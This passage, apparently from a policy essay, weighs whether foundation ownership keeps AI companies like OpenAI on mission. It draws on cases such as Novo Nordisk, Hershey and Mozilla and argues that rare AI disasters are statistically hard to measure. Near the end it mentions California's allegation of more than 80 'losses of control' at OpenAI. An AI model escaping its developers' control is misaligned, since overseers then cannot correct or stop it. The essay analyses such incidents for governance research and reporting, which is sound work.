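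Hwang and Lund would credit such persistence partly to a shared purpose. Eldar and Ørberg think the foundation mainly wanted a long-term source of income. Either motive would have led to the same decision, so the case doesn't show which explanation is right. It does suggest that foundation control can help a company persist with work that eventually makes money. But an AI company may never earn anything from canceling a dangerous product.

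Novo Nordisk differs less from OpenAI than OpenAI's critics suggest. They cite it as a better model because, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, its foundation has a fully independent board. But in November 2025, after a dispute over how quickly to renew the company's board, the foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, also became chair of the company. The foundation used its votes to change the company's leadership when the business was in trouble, but there is no known case of it doing so to make the company earn less.

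A foundation that owns a company for income may also decide to sell it. The Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, sold its last shares in the drugmaker Wellcome to Glaxo in 1995 because it did not want to depend on one business. For the trust, selling was a sensible way to pay for more research. According to Eldar and Ørberg, OpenAI's 2025 restructuring appears to have moved it towards the same income model. If OpenAI's charity comes to value the company mainly for the grants it can fund, the conflict between mission and profit will fade because the mission has changed.

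In 2002, Hershey's trust tried to sell its controlling stake in the chocolate company. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, went to court to stop the sale, saying it would hurt the local community, and the trust abandoned it. Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff (2008) found that, after adjusting for market movements, Hershey's shares rose over 25% on news of the sale and fell nearly 12% after its cancellation. They argued that the intervention did nothing for the schoolchildren the trust was meant to help. State officials may therefore protect voters' jobs more eagerly than a charity's purpose. The headquarters clause in California's agreement with OpenAI raises the same concern.

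Mozilla has a mission closer to OpenAI's and no outside shareholders, but it depends on Google for most of its revenue. Google pays to be the default search engine in Mozilla's Firefox browser. In 2025 Mozilla's finance chief testified in the US government's antitrust case against Google that losing these payments could put Firefox out of business. An AI charity that kept out investors could end up just as dependent on the company that supplied its computing.

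### Deaths can be counted, but averted disasters can't

The hospital study by Joynt and colleagues covered about 1.8 million patients at the converting hospitals, enough that a modest rise in the death rate would probably have shown up within two years. Some harms from AI, such as fraud or bad medical advice, are common enough to study in this way, but the worst harms that safety committees are meant to prevent are too rare.

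Suppose that an AI company has a 1% chance of causing a disaster in any year, and that a change of ownership doubles this to 2%. The chance of getting through ten years without a disaster falls only from about 90% to 82%. Ten years without a disaster would therefore be likely under either structure, and would provide almost no evidence about whether the new one was safe. Even if people were willing to wait for more data, 20 such companies watched for ten years each would on average produce two disasters in total under the old structure and four under the new one. Chance alone could easily produce a difference that small.

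A short follow-up can also mislead by missing later failures. The arrangement at Ben & Jerry's lasted about 20 years before it broke down publicly, so a study like the JAMA one would have counted it as a success. AI companies are also poor comparison groups for one another, because if one lab slows down, its customers and researchers may move to a rival and make the rival more dangerous. Herpfer and colleagues found a mild version of this problem when patients moved to neighboring hospitals, but those hospitals, unlike AI labs, were not racing to build the same product.

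Near misses are more common than disasters and easier to study. But California's complaint alleges more than 80 losses of control, and that count is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran, what it counted as losing control, and how often the same thing happened at other companies. A company that tests more and reports honestly could look worse than a careless one.

Hospital researchers have fewer of these problems because the US government requires every hospital that treats Medicare patients to file a standard yearly cost report. This let Herpfer and colleagues follow the same hospitals before and after they changed owners. Thomsen and colleagues similarly relied on Denmark's official register of industrial foundations. If charities and companies both had to report AI incidents under a common definition, researchers could make at least some of the same comparisons. Reporting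 would have to start before a lab converts, because nobody can reconstruct the earlier record afterwards.
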